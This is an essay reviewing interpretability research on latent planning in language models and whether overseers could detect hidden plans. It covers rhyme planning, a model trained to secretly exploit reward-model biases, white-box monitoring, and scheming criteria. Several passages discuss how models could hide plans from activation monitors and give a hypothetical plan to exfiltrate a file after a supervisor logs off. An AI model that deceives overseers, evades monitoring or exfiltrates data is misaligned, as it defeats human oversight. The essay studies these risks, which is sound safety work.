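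A commenter under the essay objected that the hidden reasoning in that study was so minimal that it could easily fit in a single forward pass. The same objection applies to the cosine. The hope for monitoring rests on harder cases, in which a model would have to write out its reasoning to work out why it should deceive its developers or how to do so without getting caught. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) takes a middle position. It recommends that people keep using chains of thought for communication, but not treat them as sufficient explanations without checking them against the model's internals.

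The argument depends most on the third of its five steps, because planning ahead is harmless if the text still reveals what matters. The cosine example supports that step well enough. The last step is the weakest, because it infers a hidden strategy from a single hidden division. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the largest. They still think planning merits monitoring, because the ability grew with model size.

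Training could also push models in that direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a small set of internal representations that a model is ready to put into words from a much larger amount of automatic processing. Discussing that paper in *No Space Like J-Space* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that, under enough selection pressure, a capable system would move any behaviour it didn't want detected into the automatic part. But scheming is much harder without explicit reasoning. The argument therefore depends on how much a model can work out before it has to write something down, which Korbak and colleagues expect to increase.

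## The second reading: a plan that can be found and edited can be monitored

On the second reading, the couplet is good news because Lindsey and colleagues found the "rabbit" plan in the model's activations. Overseers could look for more dangerous plans in the same way, by inspecting activations as well as text (white-box monitoring). The pessimistic argument assumes that they mostly read the text.

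The couplet suits this argument well. The plan was on one token, so the researchers had little to search, and it consisted of ordinary features that people could label from other texts. They found it although they had expected improvisation, and when they edited it, the line changed as the graph predicted. An overseer could use such edits both to check whether people have labelled a feature correctly and to intervene.

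The plan also appeared early enough to act on, since "rabbit" was active seven tokens before the model wrote it. If a model represented "blackmail" that far ahead of writing an email, a monitor could stop the email before the model sent it.

This argument depends on harmful plans resembling the plan for a rhyme. The best early evidence for that possibility comes from a model that was concealing something.

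### A model with a secret

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores the language model's answers. The scores only approximate what people want, so the language model can get high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a variant of Claude that tries to do this without disclosing it. They trained it on fictional documents about an Oxford study that listed biases reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on some of these biases and held others back for testing. They also penalized it for mentioning the biases.

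The model also began acting on the biases that the researchers had held back. For example, according to the documents, reward models score a poem higher if a rhyming "meta" verse about the poem follows it. Nobody trained the model to add these verses, but it added them more often as it trained on the other biases. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not only a list of habits.

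Asking the model about that aim is not much use. *Split Personality Training* (2026) tested an open replica built on Llama 3.3 70B, and in a simple baseline the replica admitted to exploiting reward models 0% of the time. Reviewers can't work out the biases from its answers alone either, because the biases are fictional.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on the original model, using data that included the fictional documents but no dialogues. One feature represented the biases in the Oxford study, and in ordinary text it was active almost only in passages that mentioned the study or those biases. They then formatted 100 short questions and statements as exchanges between a human and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100, whatever the topic. Without the dialogue formatting, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris,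 which touches on one of the biases. Five related features showed a similar but less uniform pattern, with activity in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in no more than 3% of the plain versions.

So the model represented its hidden aim whenever it was playing the assistant, even when it had no opportunity to pursue that aim. If the lasting goals that worry Balesni and colleagues are represented in the same constant way, an auditor could look for them using harmless prompts, without needing to catch the model misbehaving.

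A feature can be active without affecting the output, so the researchers also traced how the model produced some of the biased behaviours. In the graph for a poem, the bias features combined with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a text that seems finished, and these led to the extra verse. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability of a meta verse fell from about 48% to about 12%.

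In another test, Marks and colleagues asked the model about top law schools. After listing five, the model told the user in 42% of 50 samples to call 9-1-1 if they ever witnessed a crime, and in another 56% it urged them to vote. Both match biases in the fictional study, but the researchers had trained the model only on the voting one. Suppressing the bias features cut the rates to 6% and 0% respectively, so the same features drove both the trained behaviour and the untrained one.

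These results come from individual prompts, and anyone reading the answers would notice something wrong, such as a crime warning under a list of law schools. But the activations showed why the warning was there, which a reader would have struggled to work out from the answer alone.

The experiment doesn't demonstrate latent planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because it doesn't trace the planning of any later word. It is better evidence that overseers can find a lasting goal than that they can find a particular plan for achieving it.

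### Why a plan might use ordinary concepts

There is a more general reason to expect plans to be readable. A plan has to influence many later words. In the couplet, the "rabbit" features had to promote a comparison in the middle of the line and the word itself at the end. If the network stored plans in a format used only for plans, each computation that used a plan would have to learn that format separately. The network has less to learn if it reuses the representation of "rabbit" that those computations can already handle.

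Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about internal reasoning in general. With a common format, a model's intermediate results can be "written once and read by many neural processes." The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives an example in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it looks up "basketball" immediately, before it is clear whether that fact will be needed. Later the model might have to name Jordan's sport, or predict that a news story will mention a basketball stadium. It helps if the model can use the same standard direction for "basketball" in both tasks, and for every other basketball player.

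Some evidence from other tasks fits this account. When Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an", the planning features seemed to represent the planned word wherever it appeared, not only in planning. The researchers could find these features with a simple program. The program selected features that were active just before the article if they made the planned word or its beginning more likely, or if the word appeared in five of the ten texts that activated them most. It found much the same features as a manual search.

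In a Spanish version of the task, a model had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun such as "pulpo", meaning octopus. The planning features were active on the English word, even though English nouns lack the grammatical gender needed to make that choice. The models seem to have reused a concept they already had.

The same kind of reuse occurs in arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59, it used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. That feature was also active when the model predicted the year in an academic citation. The citation was to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

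This is decent evidence that models plan with concepts they use elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that plans can be monitored, because Hanna and Ameisen's program worked only when the planned word was already known. An overseer usually wouldn't know it, and would need either a list of worrying concepts to search for or some way of reading everything the model represents.

Reuse also makes an active feature harder to interpret. If a model uses the same feature to plan blackmail, to read about blackmail and to refuse to commit it, an overseer can't tell which is happening just by seeing that the feature is active. With "rabbit", the researchers resolved this ambiguity by checking where the feature was active and what changed when they suppressed it. A monitor that only watches for certain concepts would make neither check, and could raise many false alarms.

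### Plans that might escape

The argument from economy applies when many parts of a network use the same information. But Nanda's review points out that if one circuit produces a concept and only one other circuit uses it, the two don't need a standard format. A plan that affected only one later step could therefore be hard to recognize, although it would also be very limited.

Habits are a bigger gap in monitoring. The model with the secret had been trained directly to recommend chocolate in recipes, and when Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Stronger paths ran straight to "chocolate" from ordinary cooking features, such as ones for herbs, which the researchers describe as a "hardwired" bias. Steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables",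 so the hidden aim had some influence, but a model with only the hardwired path would have no aim to find. Gurnee and colleagues likewise warn that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might bypass the representations their method can read.

This limits the optimistic reading less than it might seem to. A habit works only in situations like those in the model's training, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of exposing it. To pursue a goal in an unfamiliar situation, as with the 9-1-1 warnings, the model needed something more general, which in this case the researchers could read. The worst case would be a harmful habit that appears only in rare circumstances, because neither testing nor a search for goals would be likely to find it.

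Sometimes there is no plan to find at all, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out "BOMB" letter by letter.

Complicated plans pose a different difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues note that a model can represent each alternative rhyme with its own group of features, but can't have a ready-made feature for every complex plan. It presumably combines features, but the researchers don't know how. Suppose a model intends to copy a file, wait until a supervisor has logged off and then send the file to an outside address. It might represent this plan with features for files, supervisors, times and addresses, which would all be active during routine office work too. The harm lies in how the steps fit together, so a search for worrying concepts could miss the plan even if every feature in it had a correct label.

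The economy argument therefore works best for something like a rhyme or a standing goal, where one concept affects many outputs. It is less reassuring about long, many-step schemes, the main concern of people who worry about scheming. For such schemes, the better hope may be that the model has to write down some of its reasoning.

### How strongly supporters hold this view

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the most prominent supporters of this reading. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably catch a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He mentions rhyme planning as something researchers can now trace, and would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic set itself the more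 ambitious goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Amodei is less sure that this will happen soon enough. In the same essay, he writes that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He also concedes that a gap remains between understanding a model's concepts and circuits and getting practical value from that knowledge.

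Lindsey and colleagues, who did the experiments, are more guarded. They write that catching the invented cosine "suggests a path towards interpretability being applied to audit models" for hidden thought processes, but they warn against exaggerating how ready their methods are. They might get lucky and catch a problem, as they did in some of their case studies, but they see a very significant chance that the present method would miss the computation that matters for safety. They say that finding nothing wrong with a model should only very modestly reduce anyone's suspicion that it is dangerous.

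A made-up example shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit finds such goals a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has such a goal is

(0.10 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.25) ≈ 7.7%.

An audit that found nine in ten such goals would bring the chance down to about 1.1%. Even with a weak method, finding a goal is much more informative than finding nothing, because researchers can test what they found by steering the model. These tools could therefore be very useful to auditors well before anyone could use them to certify that a model is safe.

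Anthropic uses the approach in roughly that way. In 2025 the company called this kind of interpretability one of its "highest-risk, highest-reward investments" and listed it alongside real-time monitoring and other safety work. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic wrote that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment. It added that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, include interpretability evidence.

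### Planted goals and harmless rhymes

The obvious objection is that both cases were easier than the real task, because nobody had a reason to hide the rhyme and the researchers' colleagues had planted the secret goal.

The secret-goal experiment partly answers the point about hiding. Marks and colleagues penalized the model for disclosing the biases, but features for them were still readable, so training a model to keep a secret in its text doesn't necessarily remove the secret from its activations. However, the penalty applied only to what the model wrote. If developers also penalized a model whenever a monitor flagged its activations, training might favour plans that the monitor couldn't read. The economy argument gives some reason to think a plan would be difficult to hide this way, since every computation that relied on it would have to adapt to its new form. The experiment didn't test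 whether this difficulty would be enough to prevent hiding.

The objection that the goal was planted is harder to dismiss. Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal before they looked for it, and the training data contained documents that explicitly described it, which gave the transcoder a clear concept to learn. The researchers leave open whether their method could identify subtler goals that no particular document describes.

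People who didn't know the goal have sometimes been able to find it. Amodei describes what appears to be the same project, in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model an alignment problem and several "blue teams" tried to work out what it was. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools productively. This addresses the worry that researchers could find only what they already knew about, but a planted goal might still be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

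There is good evidence that it might be. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have some unusual property so that they can study it. They ran each one and its original version on 10,000 random texts, and averaged the difference between the two sets of activations over the first five tokens. This average often revealed the subject of the new training. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes showed traces of words like "culinary" on text unrelated to food. An AI agent that could see these traces was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

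Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because all the training examples shared a theme. Mixing in unrelated data removed most of the effect, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended property less well. A bias feature that is active in every dialogue looks like a similar artifact. Nanda's review, discussing a later study of the same model, raises the general concern that training model organisms on a narrow subject can make them always represent that subject. The bias feature was almost never active without dialogue formatting, whereas Minder and colleagues found their traces in random web text. But the model learned to act on the biases in dialogues, so one would expect an artificial trace to appear there.

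Unnatural training doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for readability, since one tool worked better on more natural models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested the logit lens, which converts activations directly into scores for tokens, on 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. The tool was better at detecting quirks in models that had kept more of their original abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 between its performance and the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. However, training on synthetic documents, which was also part of the recipe for the secret goal, did leave artificial traces in the activations. So the way researchers plant a behaviour can make it easier or harder to find, depending on the tool, and results from model organisms don't err in one predictable direction.

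A planted goal can also be hard to find. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a tool that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. When it was applied to the open replica of the model with the secret goal, the model reported 16 of 52 planted behaviours but never stated that it was trying to please reward models. An overseer with that list would have known about some odd behaviours but not the goal that connected them.

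The optimistic reading most needs cases that nobody planted, and later tools have begun to find them. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was representing the concept "fake" as it began to invent a software vulnerability, before any word suggesting deception had appeared in its text.

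## The third reading: planning a word says little about goals or about risk

The first two readings differ on whether overseers could catch a dangerous plan, but both rest on the idea that planning a rhyme is a small-scale version of one. According to the third reading, the two are not alike. Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan for "rabbit" affected one line of verse and had served its purpose once the word appeared. The plans that worry people have goals in the world, such as preventing a shutdown. They continue over many steps, and when one approach fails, the planner tries another.

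*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, to show how an impressive example can mislead a whole field. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and seemed to have invented a new phrase. But nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

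The couplet is better evidence than the swan, because Lindsey and colleagues edited the plan and measured what changed. The warning applies more to the vocabulary, since Summerfield and colleagues object to words that credit a model with beliefs and desires when a simpler description would do. "Planning" is a fair name for what happened in the couplet, but it also suggests that the model wants something, which the experiment didn't test.

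### What a rhyme would need to become a scheme

Summerfield and colleagues split the claim that AI systems scheme into several smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence. *Scheming AIs* (2023) does something similar for models that behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. Between them, and with the definition from Balesni and colleagues, they suggest that a planned word would need at least these additions:

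- The model would have to choose its words for their effects outside the text. For the kind of scheming that *Scheming AIs* describes, it would also have to care about what happens after the episode, meaning the stretch of activity that training scores.
- The aim would have to last through many steps and, in the most worrying cases, from one conversation to the next.
- If one route to the aim failed, the model would have to find another.
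- The aim would have to conflict with what the developers want, and the model would have to pursue it without instructions to do so. A model may be capable of resisting a shutdown when told to, yet have no propensity to do it otherwise.
- The model would need to represent its own situation, including that it is an AI system in training or under test, and what its overseers would object to.
- It would have to use that knowledge to hide what it was doing.

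The couplet experiment comes closest to showing a model finding another route to a goal. If the model's goal was to rhyme, it lost one way of doing so when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and it used "habit" instead. But "habit" was already available, so the model didn't have to search for it, and when the researchers injected "green", the model abandoned the rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" also removes the plan rather than putting an obstacle in its way. A closer test would leave "rabbit" active, force an awkward word into the middle of the line, and check whether the model still ended the line with "rabbit".

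### Looking for a goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested goals more directly in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through small mazes one step at a time toward a marked square. When a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, it succeeded every time. In another version there was a key but no door, and the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. The researchers conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Some of what looks like goal pursuit may therefore be habit.

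Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to recover the model's internal map of the maze. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate, which suggests that many of its mistakes came from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. Its plans were harder to recover. From activations recorded before the model began reasoning, a probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, though that is still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. But copying activations into a single layer didn't change the model's moves, and the paper leaves open whether these representations cause the behaviour.

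In this task, the prompt stated the goal and the researchers could calculate the best move at every step. Even there, the evidence that an internal plan drives behaviour is weaker than it is for "rabbit". There is also no established method for determining which goals a model has.

Another reason for doubt is that models often fail inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that the classic dangerous scenario requires a system that pursues the wrong objective coherently over a long period. They put the same questions to models at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

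error = bias² + variance

When a model picks the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias, as one would expect if it were pursuing the wrong goal. If its wrong answers are scattered, the error is mostly variance. Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest.

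These results are evidence against long, coherent schemes in the models tested, but don't rule them out. Those models included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini and are well behind today's best. Science questions and coding tasks give a model little reason to pursue a hidden goal, so they may not reveal one. Larger reasoning budgets and combining several attempts reduced the inconsistency, and developers have good commercial reasons to do both. Hägele and colleagues still expect failures, but ones that look more like industrial accidents, and think this makes it more important to study flawed training objectives.

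### An older question about computing ahead

Before the couplet study, researchers were asking the more basic question of whether models prepare for later tokens at all (pre-caching) or only produce features that happen to help later (breadcrumbs). Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing normal training with "myopic" training, which gives a network no incentive to prepare.

On ordinary text, a small GPT-2 model reached an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had an error of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text, although nothing had trained it to leave useful information for later tokens. Based on this, Wu and colleagues (2024) favoured the breadcrumbs explanation for small models. They also suggested that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, because everything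 they computed would serve the next token.

Rofin and colleagues later trained tiny models on children's stories and found a much larger gap, with an error of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training. The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the normally trained ones, so simple syntax doesn't seem to require pre-caching, but something else in the stories does.

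In Gemma 2, a finished model, the same researchers found support for breadcrumbs. They trained a simple map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The features it relied on tended not to be the ones that mostly affect later predictions. It relied more on features that also help with the next token, which Rofin and colleagues consider strong evidence that looking ahead doesn't come from implicit planning. However, they used ordinary text, a short range and the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the size at which Nainani and colleagues found improvisation on the carrot couplet. Their result is compatible with a larger model planning a rhyme seven tokens ahead.

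Pre-caching is also a poor proxy for planning. A model pre-caches when it notes that the previous token was "A" so that a later layer can look up what usually follows "A", but this involves no planning. Conversely, a planned word can help with the next token, as "accountant" does when the model has to choose between "a" and "an". Wu and colleagues studied why training produces a feature, while the couplet experiments tested what a feature does once it exists. Neither result shows whether the model has goals, and a different result wouldn't have shown it either.

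### Planning learned one task at a time

If models had a general-purpose planner, evidence that they plan rhymes would be a reason to worry about what else they could plan. Hanna and Ameisen think the abilities they found are more piecemeal. (Emmanuel Ameisen also worked on the couplet study.) In their account, whether a model learns to plan for a task depends on its size, on how complex and common the task is, and on how much planning would reduce its training error. A small model may learn to plan ahead to choose between "a" and "an" but not to rhyme, because articles are very common and it doesn't have the capacity for both. In the successful cases, features for the planned word activate other features that prepare for it, but the circuits themselves differ.

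Other studies also suggest that planning depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before it starts writing contains about later tokens. The information was mostly about the next few tokens when the text was generated from an artificial grammar, but reached much further ahead in path-finding tasks. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvising within a single programming task.

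One of their examples is a little less reassuring than a rhyme. The model was writing a function for tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, and used the correct formula, n(n+1)(n+2)/6. When the researchers suppressed features for the "2" that it had yet to write, the model switched to a different method, which gave wrong answers. Planning a token can therefore involve the choice of a method as well as wording, but this is still very different from planning to achieve something outside the program.

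The piecemeal account may also become less accurate as models grow. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features across languages than a smaller model did, and that it used the same addition features for sums and for journal dates. If planning circuits also become more shared, evidence from one task will be more informative about others. So far, these findings cover only concepts and arithmetic and don't show a shared planner.

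### What training rewards

Ordinary pretraining may put little pressure on models to plan, because it uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own earlier output. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a simple planning task that two types of network failed to learn when trained this way.

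Suppose a model is learning to write routes out of a junction where five corridors lead off and one reaches the exit. Only the first turn requires foresight. When the model predicts the second step during training, the text already contains the correct first turn, so the model only has to follow the corridor. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that the crucial early decision then gets too little training signal. When the model later writes a route by itself, it has to guess the first turn and will be wrong four times in five.

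Hanna and Ameisen apply the same reasoning to the articles "a" and "an". If a model fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model gets only one token wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model usually continues from its own words and receives a score for the result. A model trained this way to write poetry would score lower if it started a line it couldn't finish. Hanna and Ameisen therefore suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan.

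This is a plausible hypothesis. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B already planned on some programming tasks, but less successfully than the version tuned to follow instructions. Later training therefore seemed to refine planning rather than create it, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Teacher forcing doesn't remove all pressure to plan either. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, networks trained only to predict the next token still held information about later steps of a path.

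The hypothesis matters for the third reading because reinforcement learning may also supply some of what the rhyme example lacks. Hägele and colleagues point out that language models aren't optimizers before reinforcement learning and have to be trained to act like them. If the same training strengthens both planning and the pursuit of outcomes, planning a word and planning an outcome could become more closely linked.

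### When a finding should change the odds

The third reading also makes a claim about evidence. Learning that models plan rhymes should change an estimate of how hard alignment is only if the finding is more likely in one kind of world than in the other. In terms of odds,

new odds of hard to easy = old odds × P(finding | hard) / P(finding | easy).

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose someone starts with even odds that alignment is hard. If the chance of finding planned rhymes is 0.9 whether alignment is hard or easy, the odds stay even. If the chance is 0.9 when alignment is hard and 0.6 when it is easy, the odds move to 3 to 2, a 60% probability that alignment is hard.

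Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation, so they might have put the chance of finding a plan at only 0.2. But if that chance was the same whether or not the model was dangerous, finding a plan would be surprising without changing the odds that the model was dangerous.

There is a good case that a model would be nearly as likely to plan its rhymes if alignment were easy as if it were hard. Planning improves verse, so training can favor it in a capable model whether or not the model's goals match its developers' intentions. The case for a difference is that hidden scheming requires some ability to plan without writing the plan down, while alignment might be easy because models are myopic and never prepare for later words. The couplet is evidence against such myopia. But Wu and colleagues had already found signs in 2024 that larger models were less myopic, so anyone who took that trend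 seriously should have changed their estimate of the risk less when the couplet appeared.

The researchers also managed to read the plan, which might be more likely if alignment is easy. Suppose the chance of reading a plan, given that there is one, is 0.5 if alignment is hard and 0.75 if it is easy. Reading the plan then multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by 2/3, which takes them from 3 to 2 back to even. Someone who accepts part of both earlier readings could therefore end up with the same odds they started with.

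Finding a lasting, harmful goal that nobody had planted would be more informative. If the chance of finding one were 0.3 in the hard world and 0.05 in the easy one, the discovery would move even odds to 6 to 1 in favor of the hard world.

### The discoverers' reply

Lindsey and colleagues do argue that models represent future goal states and "use these goal representations internally to select for goal-maximizing behavior". Their examples are the couplet and the invented cosine.

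In both cases, the model used a representation of an end point to select the steps toward it, and a more dangerous plan would need that structure too. But the goals here were a word and a number, and each stopped mattering within a short piece of text. The reply shows that models can work backward from an end point, but not which end points they have or whether they keep them.

The model that secretly tried to please reward models is a better reply to the third reading than the rhyming example, because it kept the same aim across dialogues. Lindsey and colleagues think training tied the aim to the assistant character because that was the simplest mechanism available. But researchers had deliberately trained the model to have this aim, and the experiment didn't show it making long plans to achieve it.

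Finding a lasting goal combined with long plans would require a different kind of search. Hanna and Ameisen note that a hidden goal may never produce a single revealing word to trace back from. Researchers would have to start from a broader action, such as refusing or giving advice, find a direction in the activations that corresponds to it, and trace what activated that direction.

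## How common planning is across models, and how far ahead it reaches

All three interpretations depend on how much models plan. If they plan only a word or two ahead, a hidden plan can't do much harm, and being able to read it is only a small achievement. If they plan whole paragraphs, both the risk and the ability to read plans matter much more. Evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku can't settle the question, because it comes from a single model that outsiders can't inspect. Several groups have since looked for planning in open models, and their results seem to conflict. One study reports that implicit planning is universal in models with 1 billion parameters or more, while another finds that a model with 14 billion parameters rarely plans several tokens ahead.

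### An animal that nobody planned

Hanna and Ameisen use two causal tests for latent planning, one for forward planning and one for backward planning, and require a model to pass both. Many earlier studies checked only whether a probe could predict a later word, which may be possible even when a model has no plan.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated an earlier probing study that used ordinary text. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They then trained a probe to predict that animal from activations at the end of the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first. A perfect score is 1, and guessing among the four possible animals would score roughly 0.25.

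Next, they replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, the other animal should have appeared. It appeared less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and the original animal usually stayed. Perhaps the probe had learned that certain openings tend to lead to certain animals. The words before the animal didn't suggest a plan either. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

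Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the swap could have missed a plan spread over several positions. Still, probes alone aren't enough to determine how common planning is.

### Choosing "an" for an accountant

The clearest evidence of planning in open models comes from a very short-range task. Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and recorded the next word that five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters produced. Only 105 of the professions and objects need "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the two articles separately.

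All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models never wrote "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes did, and only the largest wrote it in more than 80% of the cases that called for "an".

Small models sometimes fail even when they can produce the right answer. In another task, some dogs leave and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are", depending on how many remain. Small models got the number right but the verb wrong, writing things like "there are 1 dog". The 8-billion-parameter model didn't have this problem, so the size at which planning appears varies even between such similar tasks.

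Part of the improvement with size may come from a stronger tendency to keep sentences grammatical. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, small models still gave the right number, while models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed the number to agree with the verb. Looking ahead to get agreement right is of little use to a model whose output depends little on agreement.

To test for planning directly, the researchers identified features for the expected noun that were active before the article. Where a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero made it less likely to do so. Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features did not have this effect. The planning features made almost no difference when the right answer was "a", presumably because the model would write "a" by default.

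The researchers tested whether an "accountant" feature makes "an" more likely simply because the two words go together, with no planning involved. They changed the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed, and the effect was much weaker. The noun must therefore influence the article largely through intermediate features, including ones for saying "a" or "an".

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models seem to have the same mechanism, but it works less reliably. When they failed to write "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. In the 14-billion-parameter model, many were active either way. The models did worse on the Spanish version of the task, which uses "el" and "la". No model correctly chose "la" more than 60% of the time, few planning features were active, and editing them changed little. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 isn't good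 enough at Spanish.

This is real planning by their definition, but it reaches only to the word after next.

### A rhyme fetched near the end of the line

Rhyming couplets require a model to plan much further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3-32B write the first lines of 985 couplets on 43 topics, then had the five smaller models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if words with matching vowel sounds, such as "craze" and "page", are counted as rhymes.

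Attribution graphs suggested that the model does little to plan the ending of the second line before starting it. As the ending approaches, features that detect it cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound are active. Those features then help select a word. For "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", and features for the sound "-ayed" led to "laid".

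The researchers then tried to change the rhyme in advance by suppressing the features for the first line's rhyme sound at the end of that line and strengthening those from a different couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if matching vowels are counted. This is a respectable result, since the model rhymed only 60% of the time without the intervention, and it meets the first condition for planning.

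The second condition requires the earlier words to set up the new rhyme. Steering did change those words, but the changes didn't necessarily make the new rhyme fit better. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the steered model complete each. If the steered line had been written to fit the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often from it than from the original line. It produced the rhyme about equally often from both.

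Another version of the test gave results a little more favourable to planning. Without steering, the models gave the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original line, but only about 60% after the steered one. However, the researchers included only couplets that had rhymed in the first place, which inflates the first figure. The results for the two largest models slightly favoured planning on both tests.

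The models showed some signs of planning across a short phrase. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", active before it wrote "in the night". The researchers used such features to steer the models on 100 story openings. Some of the resulting sentences led up to the feature's word with a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream", and this happened more often in larger models. But few outputs made sense while also containing the word and leading up to it, and the effect depended heavily on the steering strength.

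Claude 3.5 Haiku did much better on the comparable test. It ended its line with an injected word in 70% of cases, and often constructed the line to lead up to that word. The Qwen-3 results show no sign of planning on that scale.

### Twenty-three models

*What's the plan?* draws the broadest conclusion of these studies. It finds evidence of planning in all 23 models it covers, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

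Its method is simpler than attribution graphs. To steer a model from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", the researchers averaged its activations over 85 first lines with each ending, and took the difference:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")

They added this vector at a single token near the end of a new first line, then had the model write the second line. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering was much less effective only in a few models that already rhymed poorly.

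Words before the rhyme changed too. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward the rhyme "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether such words prepare for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the second line had been written toward a rhyme, its remaining words alone should help the model guess that rhyme. Every model recovered the original rhyme more often than chance, and did about as well at recovering the new rhyme from lines written under steering.

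In the experiment where Hanna and Ameisen found no clear preparation, they tested whether a steered line suited the new rhyme better than the original line did. *What's the plan?* tested whether a line suited its rhyme more than chance would predict, and a model could pass that test by preparing only the last few words. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention that carried rhyme information into the second line usually mattered most toward the end of the line, which fits the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found. So the finding that models plan from 1 billion parameters is compatible with their planning only a few words ahead.

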